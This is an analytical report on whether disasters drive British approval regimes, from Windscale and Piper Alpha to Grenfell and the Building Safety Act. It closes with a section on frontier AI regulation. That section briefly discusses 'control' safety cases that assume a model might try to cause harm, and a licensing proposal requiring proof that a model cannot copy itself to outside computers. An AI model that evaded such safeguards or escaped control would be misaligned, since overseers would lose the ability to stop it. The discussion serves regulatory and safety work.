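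Pickles later told the Grenfell inquiry that changing the building regulations "wasn't immediately urgent". He agreed he had treated the coroner's advice with some scepticism because officials had told him the inquest had heard confused evidence (Inside Housing's *Former minister admits scepticism over Lakanal recommendations*). Stephen Williams, the minister responsible for building regulations from 2013 to 2015, never read the coroner's letter. A group of MPs wrote to him several times urging faster action (the Fire Industry Association's *Minister responsible for implementing Lakanal fire recommendations never read them*, 2022).

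The new edition had not appeared by 14 June 2017, when a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower spread to the building's combustible cladding. The fire brigade did not withdraw its advice to stay put until almost two hours after the first emergency call. Contractors had finished installing the cladding in 2016, so even a new edition published on schedule would probably have come too late to change the design. If ministers had clarified the guidance soon after the coroner's letter, the designers might have chosen safer cladding.

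### The Hackitt review

Ministers asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired HSE until 2016, to review the building regulations and fire safety. In her final report, *Building a Safer Future*, published in May 2018, she repeated her earlier finding that the system for high-rise and complex buildings was "not fit for purpose". Her 53 recommendations included clear legal duties for clients, designers, contractors and owners, and a Joint Competent Authority to oversee residential blocks of about ten storeys or more (Taylor Wessing's *Hackitt recommends new regulatory regime for high rise residential buildings* (2018)).

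Much of this came from the industries that HSE already regulated. Chemical sites had a similar joint authority, and the idea that a building's owner should present a safety case came from chemical plants and oil platforms. Hackitt's reasoning also resembled Cullen's after Piper Alpha. In a statement published by the UK government (2018), she argued that "simply adding more prescription" or banning particular practices would not deal with the root causes. Ministers banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new tall residential buildings that December, and also began work on a new regulatory system.

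Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in April 2022, almost five years after the Grenfell fire. There is little sign that a similar law was coming before the fire, since ministers had not treated even a revision of the guidance as urgent. The idea of a safety case already existed, but the fire led ministers to appoint someone who knew it well and to act on her advice.

### What the Building Safety Act requires

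The Act's main rules for occupied buildings apply to residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. The duty holder is the "accountable person", usually the owner of the common parts or the organisation responsible for repairing them. If a building has several, the one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person.

Accountable persons must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, and take all reasonable steps to control them. The principal accountable person must register the building and prepare a safety case report that sets out the assessment and those steps. When the Building Safety Regulator asks, that person must also apply for a building assessment certificate. The regulator must refuse the certificate if it is not satisfied that the accountable persons are meeting their duties. But a refusal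 does not by itself make it unlawful for residents to stay. The regulator has to use other powers, such as ordering improvements, prosecuting, or asking a tribunal to appoint a new manager. An occupied block therefore needs a safety case but, unlike an offshore installation, does not need the regulator's acceptance to stay in use, so residents do not lose their homes over a failed application.

The regulator has a stronger veto over new buildings, which pass through three "gateways":

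- At gateway 1, before planning permission, the regulator advises the planning authority on fire safety.
- At gateway 2, it checks the detailed design against the building regulations. Construction may not begin without its approval.
- At gateway 3, it checks the finished building. Nobody may move in until it has issued a completion certificate.

Gateways 2 and 3, which took effect in October 2023, require the regulator's approval, but the regulator assesses compliance with the building regulations rather than a safety case. Building control bodies already checked designs before the Act, but developers could choose a private inspector and could start work before anyone had approved the full plans. The new system ended both practices for tall blocks.

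### Delays and a change of regulator

The regulator is supposed to decide on a new building at gateway 2 within 12 weeks. In the summer of 2025 the median approval took 43 weeks, and the regulator approved only 39 per cent of the applications it decided. It set up a specialist unit that August. A year later, the median approval for new buildings took 22 weeks and the approval rate was 91 per cent (Fire Safety Matters' *“Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%” reports Building Safety Regulator* (2026)).

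Work on existing buildings was slower. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data April to June 2026* (2026) contains the official figures.

| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median approval time | Cases in progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New buildings and conversions | 37 | 89% | 22 weeks | 138 |
| Replacing unsafe external walls | 85 | 85% | 35 weeks | 342 |
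| Internal work | 237 | 73% | 28 weeks | 952 |

Slow decisions delay new blocks of homes and can also leave residents living for longer with walls known to be unsafe.

The approval rate leaves out applications that never reach a decision. Between 11 May and 1 August 2026 the regulator decided 340 applications and approved 82 per cent of them. Another 300 were ruled invalid or withdrawn over the same period, according to FIS (2026), a trade body for interior contractors. Including these, about 44 per cent of the 640 applications were approved. Most of the 300 were for work on existing buildings, and 15 were for new ones. The figures do not show how much of the delay came from poor applications and how much from a shortage of assessors.

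By the autumn the rate had improved again. In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 the regulator made 403 decisions and approved 92 per cent of applications, clearing 19,409 homes, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). But 1,687 applications were still waiting, more than in June, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). The first new buildings were only approaching Gateway 3 when Inside Housing published *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly*.

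HSE ran the Building Safety Regulator at first. In January 2026 ministers made the regulator a separate body under the housing ministry, and its staff transferred that June. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) described the move as a step towards the single construction regulator that the Grenfell inquiry had recommended. Responsibility for railway safety had left HSE in a similar way twenty years earlier.

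The Act has not yet removed the danger that killed people at Grenfell. At the end of July 2026 the UK government was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres tall that had been found to have unsafe cladding. Owners had completed repairs on 1,833 of them, or 39 per cent, and had not started on 2,146. The government estimated that it had identified between 64 and 81 per cent of the buildings that would need its repair programmes.

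## Whether a disaster is necessary or sufficient

From Flixborough to Grenfell Tower, each disaster came before a change in British safety rules. This is partly because people writing the history of regulation usually start with an existing law and look back for its origins. A fair test of whether a disaster is necessary or sufficient also needs to include approval regimes that arrived without a disaster and disasters that brought no approval regime. Researchers have studied this mainly in the United States, where some disasters have changed the law much more than others.

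### Problems, proposals and politics

The best-known theory of why governments act when they do comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In one, people argue over which conditions the government should treat as problems. In another, specialists work out proposals, often years before any politician wants them. The third is politics, which includes the party in power, the demands of interest groups and the public mood. A policy window opens, usually briefly, when someone can join a problem to a ready proposal while politicians are willing to listen.

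Piper Alpha fits this description well, because the fire created an urgent problem when a model for the law already existed and ministers were willing to act. After Flixborough, ministers were also willing, but no detailed proposal was ready.

Kingdon thought a policy window could open without a disaster. A change in a statistic such as the crime rate can also open one, as the political scientist Thomas Birkland explains in a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). Kingdon thought a disaster could open a window only with what he called an accompaniment, such as a worry that people already have or a similar event not long before.

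The theory explains laws after they pass much better than it predicts them. Once a law exists, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some political support. Birkland admits his own theory has the same weakness, because nobody can tell how much attention an event will attract until its effects appear. He therefore calls a disaster a "potential" focusing event until then.

### Why an oil spill changed the law and a reactor accident did less

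Birkland (1997) tried to make Kingdon's loose idea measurable. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He recorded each event's size, such as the number of deaths or cost of the damage, and estimated how many people it might affect. He then looked at how far the subject rose on the political agenda, generally over the next two years.

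In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. A bill on oil spills had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in 1990. The 1979 partial meltdown at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Neither accident killed anyone immediately, so the death toll cannot explain the difference.

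Birkland's first explanation is that the Exxon Valdez spill did visible damage and Three Mile Island did not. Oil covered birds, sea mammals and beaches in a place that Americans thought of as wilderness. After the spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named the Exxon Valdez, whereas oil companies testified less often and talked about spills in general. The nuclear industry was more willing to discuss its accident, because it could argue that the plant's backup systems had worked.

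The politics also differed. Opinion on nuclear power had already polarised by 1979. In the mid-1970s a new regulator had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so some of the reform that the accident might have prompted had already happened. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that the politics after a disaster varied considerably with the type of event and with how the groups in that field were organised.

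Birkland mainly measured attention, which is an important limit because Congress can hold many hearings without passing a law. Birkland also acknowledges that scholars tend to study fields where disasters are common, and so may be "selecting our cases on the dependent variable", that is, choosing cases because they already show the effect.

The economist Matthew Kahn looked at votes instead. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, took 15 votes in the House of Representatives that followed five disasters: Three Mile Island, Exxon Valdez, the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State. He compared them with votes on other environmental legislation. The full set covered 380 pieces of legislation from 1973 to 2002, according to a news summary, *Environmental Disasters Reduce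 the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007). The comparison was essentially

B = P(green vote on a disaster-linked bill) − P(green vote on another bill in the same year).

B was negative on average, whereas it should have been positive if disasters made members readier to regulate. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to become greener. After Three Mile Island, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57 per cent to 46 per cent in two months. Yet the House rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits by 254 votes to 135, and refused by 235 to 147 to block operating licences in states without an approved evacuation plan. It did require the regulator to report which reactors complied with particular safety rules.

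B can be negative even when a disaster makes politicians more willing to regulate, because sponsors may propose stricter bills afterwards. Suppose a typical environmental bill gets 60 per cent support and a much stricter one would normally get 40. If a disaster raises support for the stricter bill to 50 per cent, B is still minus 10 points. Kahn recognised this problem. His list of votes also left out some easy ones, such as a 350 to 10 vote to spend more on training nuclear inspectors. All five disasters led to votes in Congress, so the study cannot show how often disasters lead to no vote.

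In his early work, Birkland assumed that a disaster makes the causes of a problem clearer. By 2019 he thought this too mechanical, because people use a disaster to promote ideas they already had. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, many of whose provisions conservatives had wanted for years. The official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004. After Ladbroke Grove, ministers likewise moved the acceptance of train operators' safety cases to HSE before Cullen had explained the crash.

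### The 1937 elixir and the stalled drug bill

The closest American parallel to Piper Alpha is a mass poisoning by a medicine in 1937. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, as a liquid, so its chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995).

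Selling an untested drug was legal. In *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, Ballentine (1981) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been in Congress for about five years. By 1937 its supporters and opponents had resolved most of their disagreements, but the bill was still stuck. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The FDA credits the public outcry with getting the bill through Congress and changing what the bill required of drug companies.

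The change added a section requiring a company to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The company could then sell the drug unless the agency objected in time, much as an offshore operator today can drill a well unless the regulator objects. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress passed a bill, also already pending, that required the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug before it could be sold.

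Even without the elixir deaths, Congress would therefore probably have passed some new drug law, but it might not have required a safety check before sale. Piper Alpha similarly added a requirement for the regulator's acceptance to a document that already existed. The FDA's accounts warrant some caution because the agency gained power it had wanted.

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, reexamined the case using the records of the FDA, congressional committees and the American Medical Association, among others. Scholars often said that new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals, and Carpenter and Sin thought this "commonplace assertion" was so widely believed that hardly anyone had tested it. Archives can show what officials and politicians wanted before a disaster and how their plans changed afterwards. But a single case that ended in a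 famous law cannot show how often similar deaths change nothing.

### The cases that histories leave out

Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge the same limitation in *Recalibrating risk*. They studied oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes that typically led to new rules, because they wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does. They also note that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricane Katrina may have produced no significant new regulation, and that the American programme to reduce acid rain, created in 1990, did not follow a crisis.

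Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, describes the history of high-tech regulation as "a path studded with incidents" and thinks it plausible that AI regulation will follow the same path. But a study of how regulation developed after incidents cannot show how often it developed without them.

Most approval regimes could follow disasters even if disasters did not make regimes more likely. In an invented example, a historian finds that eight of ten approval regimes followed a disaster in the same industry within ten years. The historian then divides the history of every dangerous industry into ten-year periods, 100 in all, and finds that 80 of them contained a disaster. Eight regimes appeared in those 80 periods and two in the other 20, so the rate was one in ten with or without a disaster.

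Real industries have accidents often enough to create this problem. If serious accidents happen at random, at an average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in the previous T years is 1 − e^(−rT). For an industry that averages one serious accident every eight years, that chance is 71 per cent over ten years and 92 per cent over twenty, so almost any new law there will seem to follow a disaster.

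In hindsight, a disaster can also seem to have caused a law when the two only coincided. Ministers had introduced the Bill for the 1974 Act before the Flixborough explosion, but the University of Reading project on the history of safety law attributes the Act's duty to protect the public partly to the explosion.

### Nine British disasters and the rules that followed

The selection problem also affects any list of British cases. Including Windscale, King's Cross and Hillsborough makes the comparison with the later safety case laws somewhat fairer, but all nine disasters below are famous. The interval is the time from each disaster to the main new safety rules, whether or not the disaster caused them.

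| Disaster | Deaths | Main report | New rules | Interval | Proposal already available | Other causes | Regulator's approval required |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, Oct 1957 | None at the time | Nov 1957 | Act passed July 1959 | 1 year 9 months | Licensing power in a 1946 Act | New power stations; liability | Yes, but the operator of Windscale was exempt |
| Flixborough, June 1974 | 28 | Apr 1975 | Safety reports, Dec 1984 | 10 years 6 months | In outline | European directive | No |
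| King's Cross, Nov 1987 | 31 | Nov 1988 | Station fire rules, 1989 | About 2 years | Power in a 1971 fire safety Act | None obvious | No new regime |
| Piper Alpha, July 1988 | 167 | Nov 1990 | Safety cases, May 1993 | 4 years 11 months | Chemical safety reports | Changes in HSE and the industry | Yes |
| Clapham Junction, Dec 1988 | 35 | Nov 1989 | Safety cases, Feb 1994 | 5 years 2 months | Offshore safety cases | Privatisation, the main cause | Yes |
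| Hillsborough, Apr 1989 | 97 | Jan 1990 | Act passed Nov 1989 | 7 months | Bill already in Parliament | Hooliganism | Yes, for football grounds |
| Ladbroke Grove, Oct 1999 | 31 | June and Sept 2001 | Revised safety cases, Dec 2000 | 1 year 3 months | Existing safety cases | Earlier criticism of Railtrack | Yes, now from HSE |
| Nimrod, Sept 2006 | 14 | Oct 2009 | New military regulator, early 2010 | About 3½ years | Existing safety cases | None obvious | Military rules, not a new statute |
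| Grenfell Tower, June 2017 | 72 | May 2018 | Building approvals, Oct 2023 | 6 years 3 months | Safety cases elsewhere | Earlier warnings | New tall blocks only |

The fastest changes came where somebody had already done most of the work before the disaster. Parliament was considering the football Bill before Hillsborough, and HSE was already assessing railway safety cases before Ladbroke Grove. The slowest change followed Flixborough, where officials had only the outline of a proposal. This pattern fits Kingdon's theory better than the idea that more deaths mean faster action. Piper Alpha killed more people than any other disaster on the list, but the new rules took almost five years.

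Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, notes that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because governments need time to assess the causes, then design and introduce a policy. Of these nine cases, only Flixborough took that long. Balleisen also suggests that reform is more likely to be significant than cosmetic if the government has already invested in a reform that others have blocked, if the disaster has identifiable victims and villains, and if people think something similar could happen to them. Repeated disasters can add to the pressure for reform.

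We can infer little about cause from the time between a disaster and a law. Safety case laws followed Piper Alpha and Clapham Junction after almost the same length of time, but while Piper Alpha was the main cause of the offshore law, the railway law came mainly from privatisation.

### Windscale and the licensing of reactors

In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for nuclear weapons caught fire and released radioactive material. On 10 February 1958 the government announced that it would license reactors. The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act received Royal Assent on 9 July 1959, as Hansard records. Ministers gave Parliament reasons other than the fire for the law, although the dates suggest that the fire caused it.

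Lord Mills, the minister of power, said that reactors were spreading beyond the state's Atomic Energy Authority (Hansard, 1958). The electricity boards were building several nuclear power stations, and a private company had just started a research reactor at Aldermaston. Under the Bill, only the Authority and government departments could build or operate a reactor without a licence. Ministers could attach conditions to a licence covering the reactor's design, construction, operation and maintenance.

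Mills named the Windscale accident only once in that speech, to show that the risk was manageable. The Bill capped a licence holder's liability at £5 million per accident, and he pointed out that claims after Windscale had come to less than £100,000. Reginald Maudling, who introduced the Bill in the Commons, did not mention the accident in his opening speech (Hansard (1959)).

The Atomic Energy Authority's exemption from licensing is even stronger evidence that ministers were not mainly trying to prevent a repeat of the fire, because the Authority ran Windscale. Mills argued that its work was experimental and that outside inspectors would need to know as much as its own scientists. The prime minister would instead direct it to follow the licensing department's codes of practice "so far as practicable". The Authority was meanwhile improving its safety organisation on the advice of a committee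 under Sir Alexander Fleck, which the prime minister had appointed after the fire.

The Labour MP Sir Frank Soskice pointed out that an Act of 1946 already gave ministers the power to prohibit unlicensed atomic energy production. Maudling had already said that this power could not provide the "regular and definite assurance" of safety that the government wanted. Nuclear companies also needed to know what they would owe after an accident and how to insure against it. The Bill made them liable whether or not they had been negligent, but limited how much they would owe.

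The fire may still have helped. It happened only four months before the announcement, and it made a remote danger easier to believe. Lord Wilmot, speaking for Labour, reminded the Lords that radioactivity had risen measurably as far away as London. Without the fire, ministers would probably still have created some form of licensing before the new power stations opened, though perhaps a year or two later. If a government paper had proposed licensing before October 1957, that would show the idea did not come from the fire. Windscale therefore doesn't refute the claim that a disaster is necessary, but gives it little support.

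### Embryos, gas pipes and self-driving cars

Britain's licensing of embryo research is a clearer challenge to the claim that a disaster is necessary. In 1978 doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. In 1982 ministers asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the implications, and in 1984 it recommended a licensing authority. Medical bodies set up a voluntary one the next year. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create a human embryo outside the body, or to use one for research, without a licence. It also banned research on embryos more than 14 days old.

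The argument was about the moral status of embryos and the future of a new technology, not about an accident. Many scientists wanted a law because they feared that research would otherwise be banned. In 1985 a Bill to ban embryo research had won a large majority in its first important Commons vote, though it later ran out of time.

Embryo research has an approval regime that arose without a disaster, which refutes the usual claim that a disaster is necessary. A defender could reasonably limit the claim to industries that can have major accidents, but that would be a different claim, and embryo research would still show that strong public concern can come from something other than a catastrophe.

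Gas is a weaker counterexample than it appears. The Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996 required companies that carried gas through a network to have a safety case accepted by HSE. The immediate reason was that Parliament had opened the household gas market to competition in 1995, and someone had to make sure that companies sharing the pipes would work together in an emergency. Railway privatisation had created much the same problem.

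Gas explosions killed people at Putney in London and Rutherglen near Glasgow in 1985, and they strongly influenced HSE's attitude to the industry. But they came eleven years before the 1996 regulations, and the problem at that time was leaking pipes, for which replacing old iron mains was a more direct remedy than a safety case. Competition explains the date and much of the content of the regulations better than the explosions do. Still, gas can't be counted as an industry without a disaster, especially since leaking Victorian mains had also caused explosions in several towns in the 1960s.

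Self-driving cars are the best test, because they can obviously cause fatal accidents. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company also needs an operator's licence to run vehicles with nobody on board responsible for the driving. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on law reform, had recommended that applicants for authorisation submit a safety case.

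No disaster involving a self-driving car in Britain preceded the Act. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, but ministers had announced the Law Commissions' review twelve days earlier. A driver using Tesla's driver-assistance system had died in Florida in 2016, so ministers and the Law Commissions had reason to know that such technology could kill. Foreign accidents may have influenced the Act's details, but they do not seem to have started the process, which ministers presented largely as a way to bring a promising industry to British roads.

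The Act is a limited counterexample. It shows that Parliament will pass such a law without a disaster, but not yet how strictly a regulator will apply it, because in 2025 ministers were still planning to have the full system in operation in the second half of 2027. The Act also does not ban every unauthorised automated feature, since a driver can use one while remaining legally responsible for the car. Only authorised vehicles may be driven without that responsibility.

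In each of these industries, some of those who would need approval had a reason to want the law. Nuclear operators got a limit on their liability, embryo researchers got protection from a ban, makers of self-driving cars got a legal way to sell them, and new gas suppliers got access to a network they did not own. Offshore carbon storage, which Britain put under the safety case rules in 2026, also depends on government support and public confidence. Where an industry needs the state's help to begin, ministers may not need a disaster to overcome its opposition.

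### Disasters that brought no approval regime

A fire at King's Cross Underground station killed 31 people in November 1987. Desmond Fennell's inquiry made 157 recommendations, and ministers responded with the Fire Precautions (Sub-surface Railway Stations) Regulations 1989, which set detailed rules on matters including smoking, fire detection and staff training. The regulations neither required London Underground to submit a safety case nor created a new approval regime. London Underground did need an accepted safety case from 1994, but under a law that ministers made for railway privatisation. Anyone counting regimes that followed a disaster within ten years would wrongly attribute that law to King's Cross.

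Hillsborough is often a poor example for the same argument, because the stadium already came under an approval regime. After a crush at Ibrox stadium in Glasgow killed 66 people in 1971, an Act of 1975 required large sports grounds to have a safety certificate from the local authority. Hillsborough had one, but it was out of date.

The Hillsborough disaster in April 1989 also came before a second approval law, the Football Spectators Act, which was passed that November and made it an offence to admit spectators to certain matches at an unlicensed ground. Ministers had introduced the Bill in January, mainly to control hooliganism through a compulsory membership scheme. Lord Justice Taylor, who led the inquiry into the disaster, rejected that scheme, and the government dropped it. The licensing authority remained and came to concentrate on safety, including the replacement of terraces with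 seats at leading clubs. Hillsborough therefore changed the purpose of a licensing system that ministers had already proposed.

Aberfan is a better counterexample. In October 1966 a heap of coal waste slid onto a Welsh village and killed 144 people, most of them children. The Mines and Quarries (Tips) Act 1969 required mine owners to keep such heaps secure, but it did not require them to get a regulator's approval of a safety case before operating. According to the University of Reading project, people saw Aberfan as a matter of public safety, separate from workers' health and safety. The disaster led to a law on that particular danger, but not to a wider regime for hazardous industries.

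Flixborough, Sea Gem and Lakanal House are also evidence that a disaster is not sufficient to produce an approval regime. Flixborough never led to one, and in the other two cases one came only after a later disaster.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that experience builds up over several. Some pairs of British disasters fit this pattern, such as Sea Gem and Piper Alpha or Lakanal House and Grenfell. But the second disaster in each pair killed many more people, which may explain the stronger response. Southall and Ladbroke Grove, only two years apart, are a more convincing case of accumulated pressure.

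Public attention may also be harder to hold than it used to be. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes and found significantly less interest during and after the Covid pandemic than before it. The study covered only six hurricanes in each period, and people may react differently to a disaster they can blame on a company.

### What remains of the three claims

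An approval regime can arise without a disaster. Embryo research is one example, and self-driving cars are an example involving dangerous technology. Even if a country needs a disaster to create its first approval regime, it can copy that regime afterwards. Britain was already licensing gunpowder factories under the Explosives Act 1875, so every later industry has had a model to copy, even if an explosion led to the earliest such law.

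Disasters do often precede approval regimes, as the weakest version of the claim says, but it is unknown whether they do so more often than chance would predict. Finding out would require a full list of British approval regimes and a record of the accidents in each industry during the years when no new law appeared.

The claim that a disaster caused a particular law is strongest for Piper Alpha and nearly as strong for Grenfell. The Nimrod accident very probably led to a new regulator, and Ladbroke Grove probably brought forward a transfer of power to HSE. The claim fails for Clapham Junction, and the evidence for Windscale supports at most the claim that the accident brought the law forward. In the strong cases, the disaster overcame the government's reluctance to act, but other industries had already supplied most of the method.

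## Frontier AI law before any catastrophe, 2023 to mid-2026

Parliament created approval regimes for embryo research and self-driving cars without waiting for a disaster. It had passed no such law for frontier AI by December 2026, although ministers from both main parties had accepted by 2024 that binding rules would probably be necessary. The European Union, California and New York did legislate without a catastrophe, but none made developers wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

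### Bletchley, Seoul and the AI Safety Institute

The launch of ChatGPT by the American company OpenAI in November 2022 first pushed ministers to act. It had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. A government white paper in March 2023 still left AI to existing regulators, who would oversee how people used it. Ministers called it "premature" to regulate the underlying models, because this could stifle innovation and slow adoption.

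According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in May 2023 to discuss whether AI could threaten human existence, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak held one at Bletchley Park that November. Shortly before it, he said the public should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

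The United States and China were among the 29 signatories of the summit's declaration, which warned of risks from frontier AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Sunak also founded the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind. It grew out of a £100 million taskforce that ministers had announced that spring, mainly to help Britain build and adopt AI. The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, but it cannot compel a company to take part or to act on a warning, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a 2026 article calling for a new law.

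In February 2024 ministers predicted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but said existing regulators were sufficient for now. At a second summit, in Seoul that May, 16 companies made voluntary commitments. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) lists the main ones: to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one.

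Most companies put such promises in a safety framework, a policy covering all their frontier models. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case would instead cover one model, and would have to show both that the thresholds were set correctly and that the company had respected them.

### A safety case for an AI model

Buhl and colleagues sketch what such a document might contain. Its objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The developer makes an "inability argument", which holds that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause serious harm. To support it, the developer identifies the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, asks experts which abilities each would require, and tests the model for those abilities. The safety case allows for some improvement after release, including a year of progress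 in the software and prompts people use with the model. If the model improves by more than that, the developer needs a new safety case.

Nobody could confirm the one in ten million figure from experience. If a model runs for n years without a catastrophe, an analyst can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n, so confirming one in ten million would take 30 million years. Offshore engineers face a similar problem with rare accidents, but they can estimate the risk from the failure records of valves and pumps. AI developers have no comparable records, so their argument depends heavily on whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case built on their sketch would be sound.

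An inability argument also stops working once a model has the ability. The AI Safety Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and its researchers published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. For models that do have dangerous abilities, they sketched a "control" safety case, which argues that safeguards would stop a model even if it tried to cause harm.

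In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on traditional safety engineering to criticise this work for concentrating on showing that a finished model is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it did not crash in tests. They also found that the cyberattack template gives evidence for one of its claims without explaining why that evidence is enough. Auditors at the Military Aviation Authority found the same fault in aircraft safety cases after the Nimrod accident.

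Their objection to "risk cases" is less convincing. Some AI researchers have proposed that a reviewer should read a case that a model is dangerous alongside the developer's case that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases. But Haddon-Cave proposed them after Nimrod as a replacement for safety cases, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence on whether adding a risk case to a safety case would help.

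### Labour's promise and the missing bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had called Sunak an "inaction man" for not legislating after Bletchley. The new government's first King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, repeated the aim but did not commit ministers to a bill in that session.

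According to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, the planned bill would have made the companies' voluntary commitments binding and given the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers. The bill would not have created an approval regime. If it had followed the Seoul commitments closely, each company would have set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model was below them.

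Once in office, Kyle said that ministers needed some humility in dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the British state. He wanted new products to have a "soft landing" while the law adapted. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised a British approach that would "test AI long before we regulate". The next month, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) still predicted that the bill would appear within weeks, but it did not. Ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, although its basic aims stayed the same.

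A dispute over copyright then complicated the bill. The House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI developers follow British copyright law when training models sold in Britain, and gave way only after the Commons kept rejecting the change. Ritchie and colleagues report that the government was expected to return to the subject in a "comprehensive" AI bill. Such a bill would be much larger and more controversial than the one Labour had promised.

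In August 2025 the government was preparing to consult on an AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The think tank, the Ada Lovelace Institute, wanted ministers to settle who would define "safe AI" and how the government could know that a system was safe to release. It thought a draft bill could appear by April or May 2026. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained 37 bills but no plans for further AI regulation, Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reported. One of the bills, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would temporarily relax existing rules so that companies could test new products, including AI. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, defended the existing policy of regulating AI "at the point of use" through regulators who knew their sectors.

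That October, *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), confirmed that the government had still not introduced the promised law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers a power to make some AI safety regulations, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it. Individual members of both Houses had introduced their own AI bills, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

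### A proposal for licensing frontier AI in Britain

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* shows what a British approval regime might look like. ControlAI is a campaign group that warns of human extinction from AI, and it proposes turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need a training licence before using more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. It would have to submit plans for reducing the risks, including procedures for shutting the model down.
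- A data centre or cloud company would need a compute licence if it could perform more than 10^17 calculations per second. It would have to track its hardware and know who its customers were.
- A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which it would get automatically unless it made the model significantly more capable.

It would be illegal to develop or deploy a system if nobody could make a "robust safety case" about its dangerous capabilities. A developer might have to show, for example, that a planned model could not copy itself to outside computers. If the regulator was not satisfied, the developer would have to stop the project before training began. The regulator's board could also order a developer to shut down an existing model.

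This would be stricter than the offshore regime in one respect, because the developer would need permission to build the system, not just to operate it. But ControlAI does not explain what would make a safety case robust, which is the hardest question for a regulator. AI has little of the recognised good practice that offshore inspectors rely on.

The compute threshold is also very low. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips, which developers commonly used in 2023, would exceed it. A data centre just above the threshold, running continuously, would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to perform the 10^25 calculations that require a training licence. A regulator would therefore have to license many organisations that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

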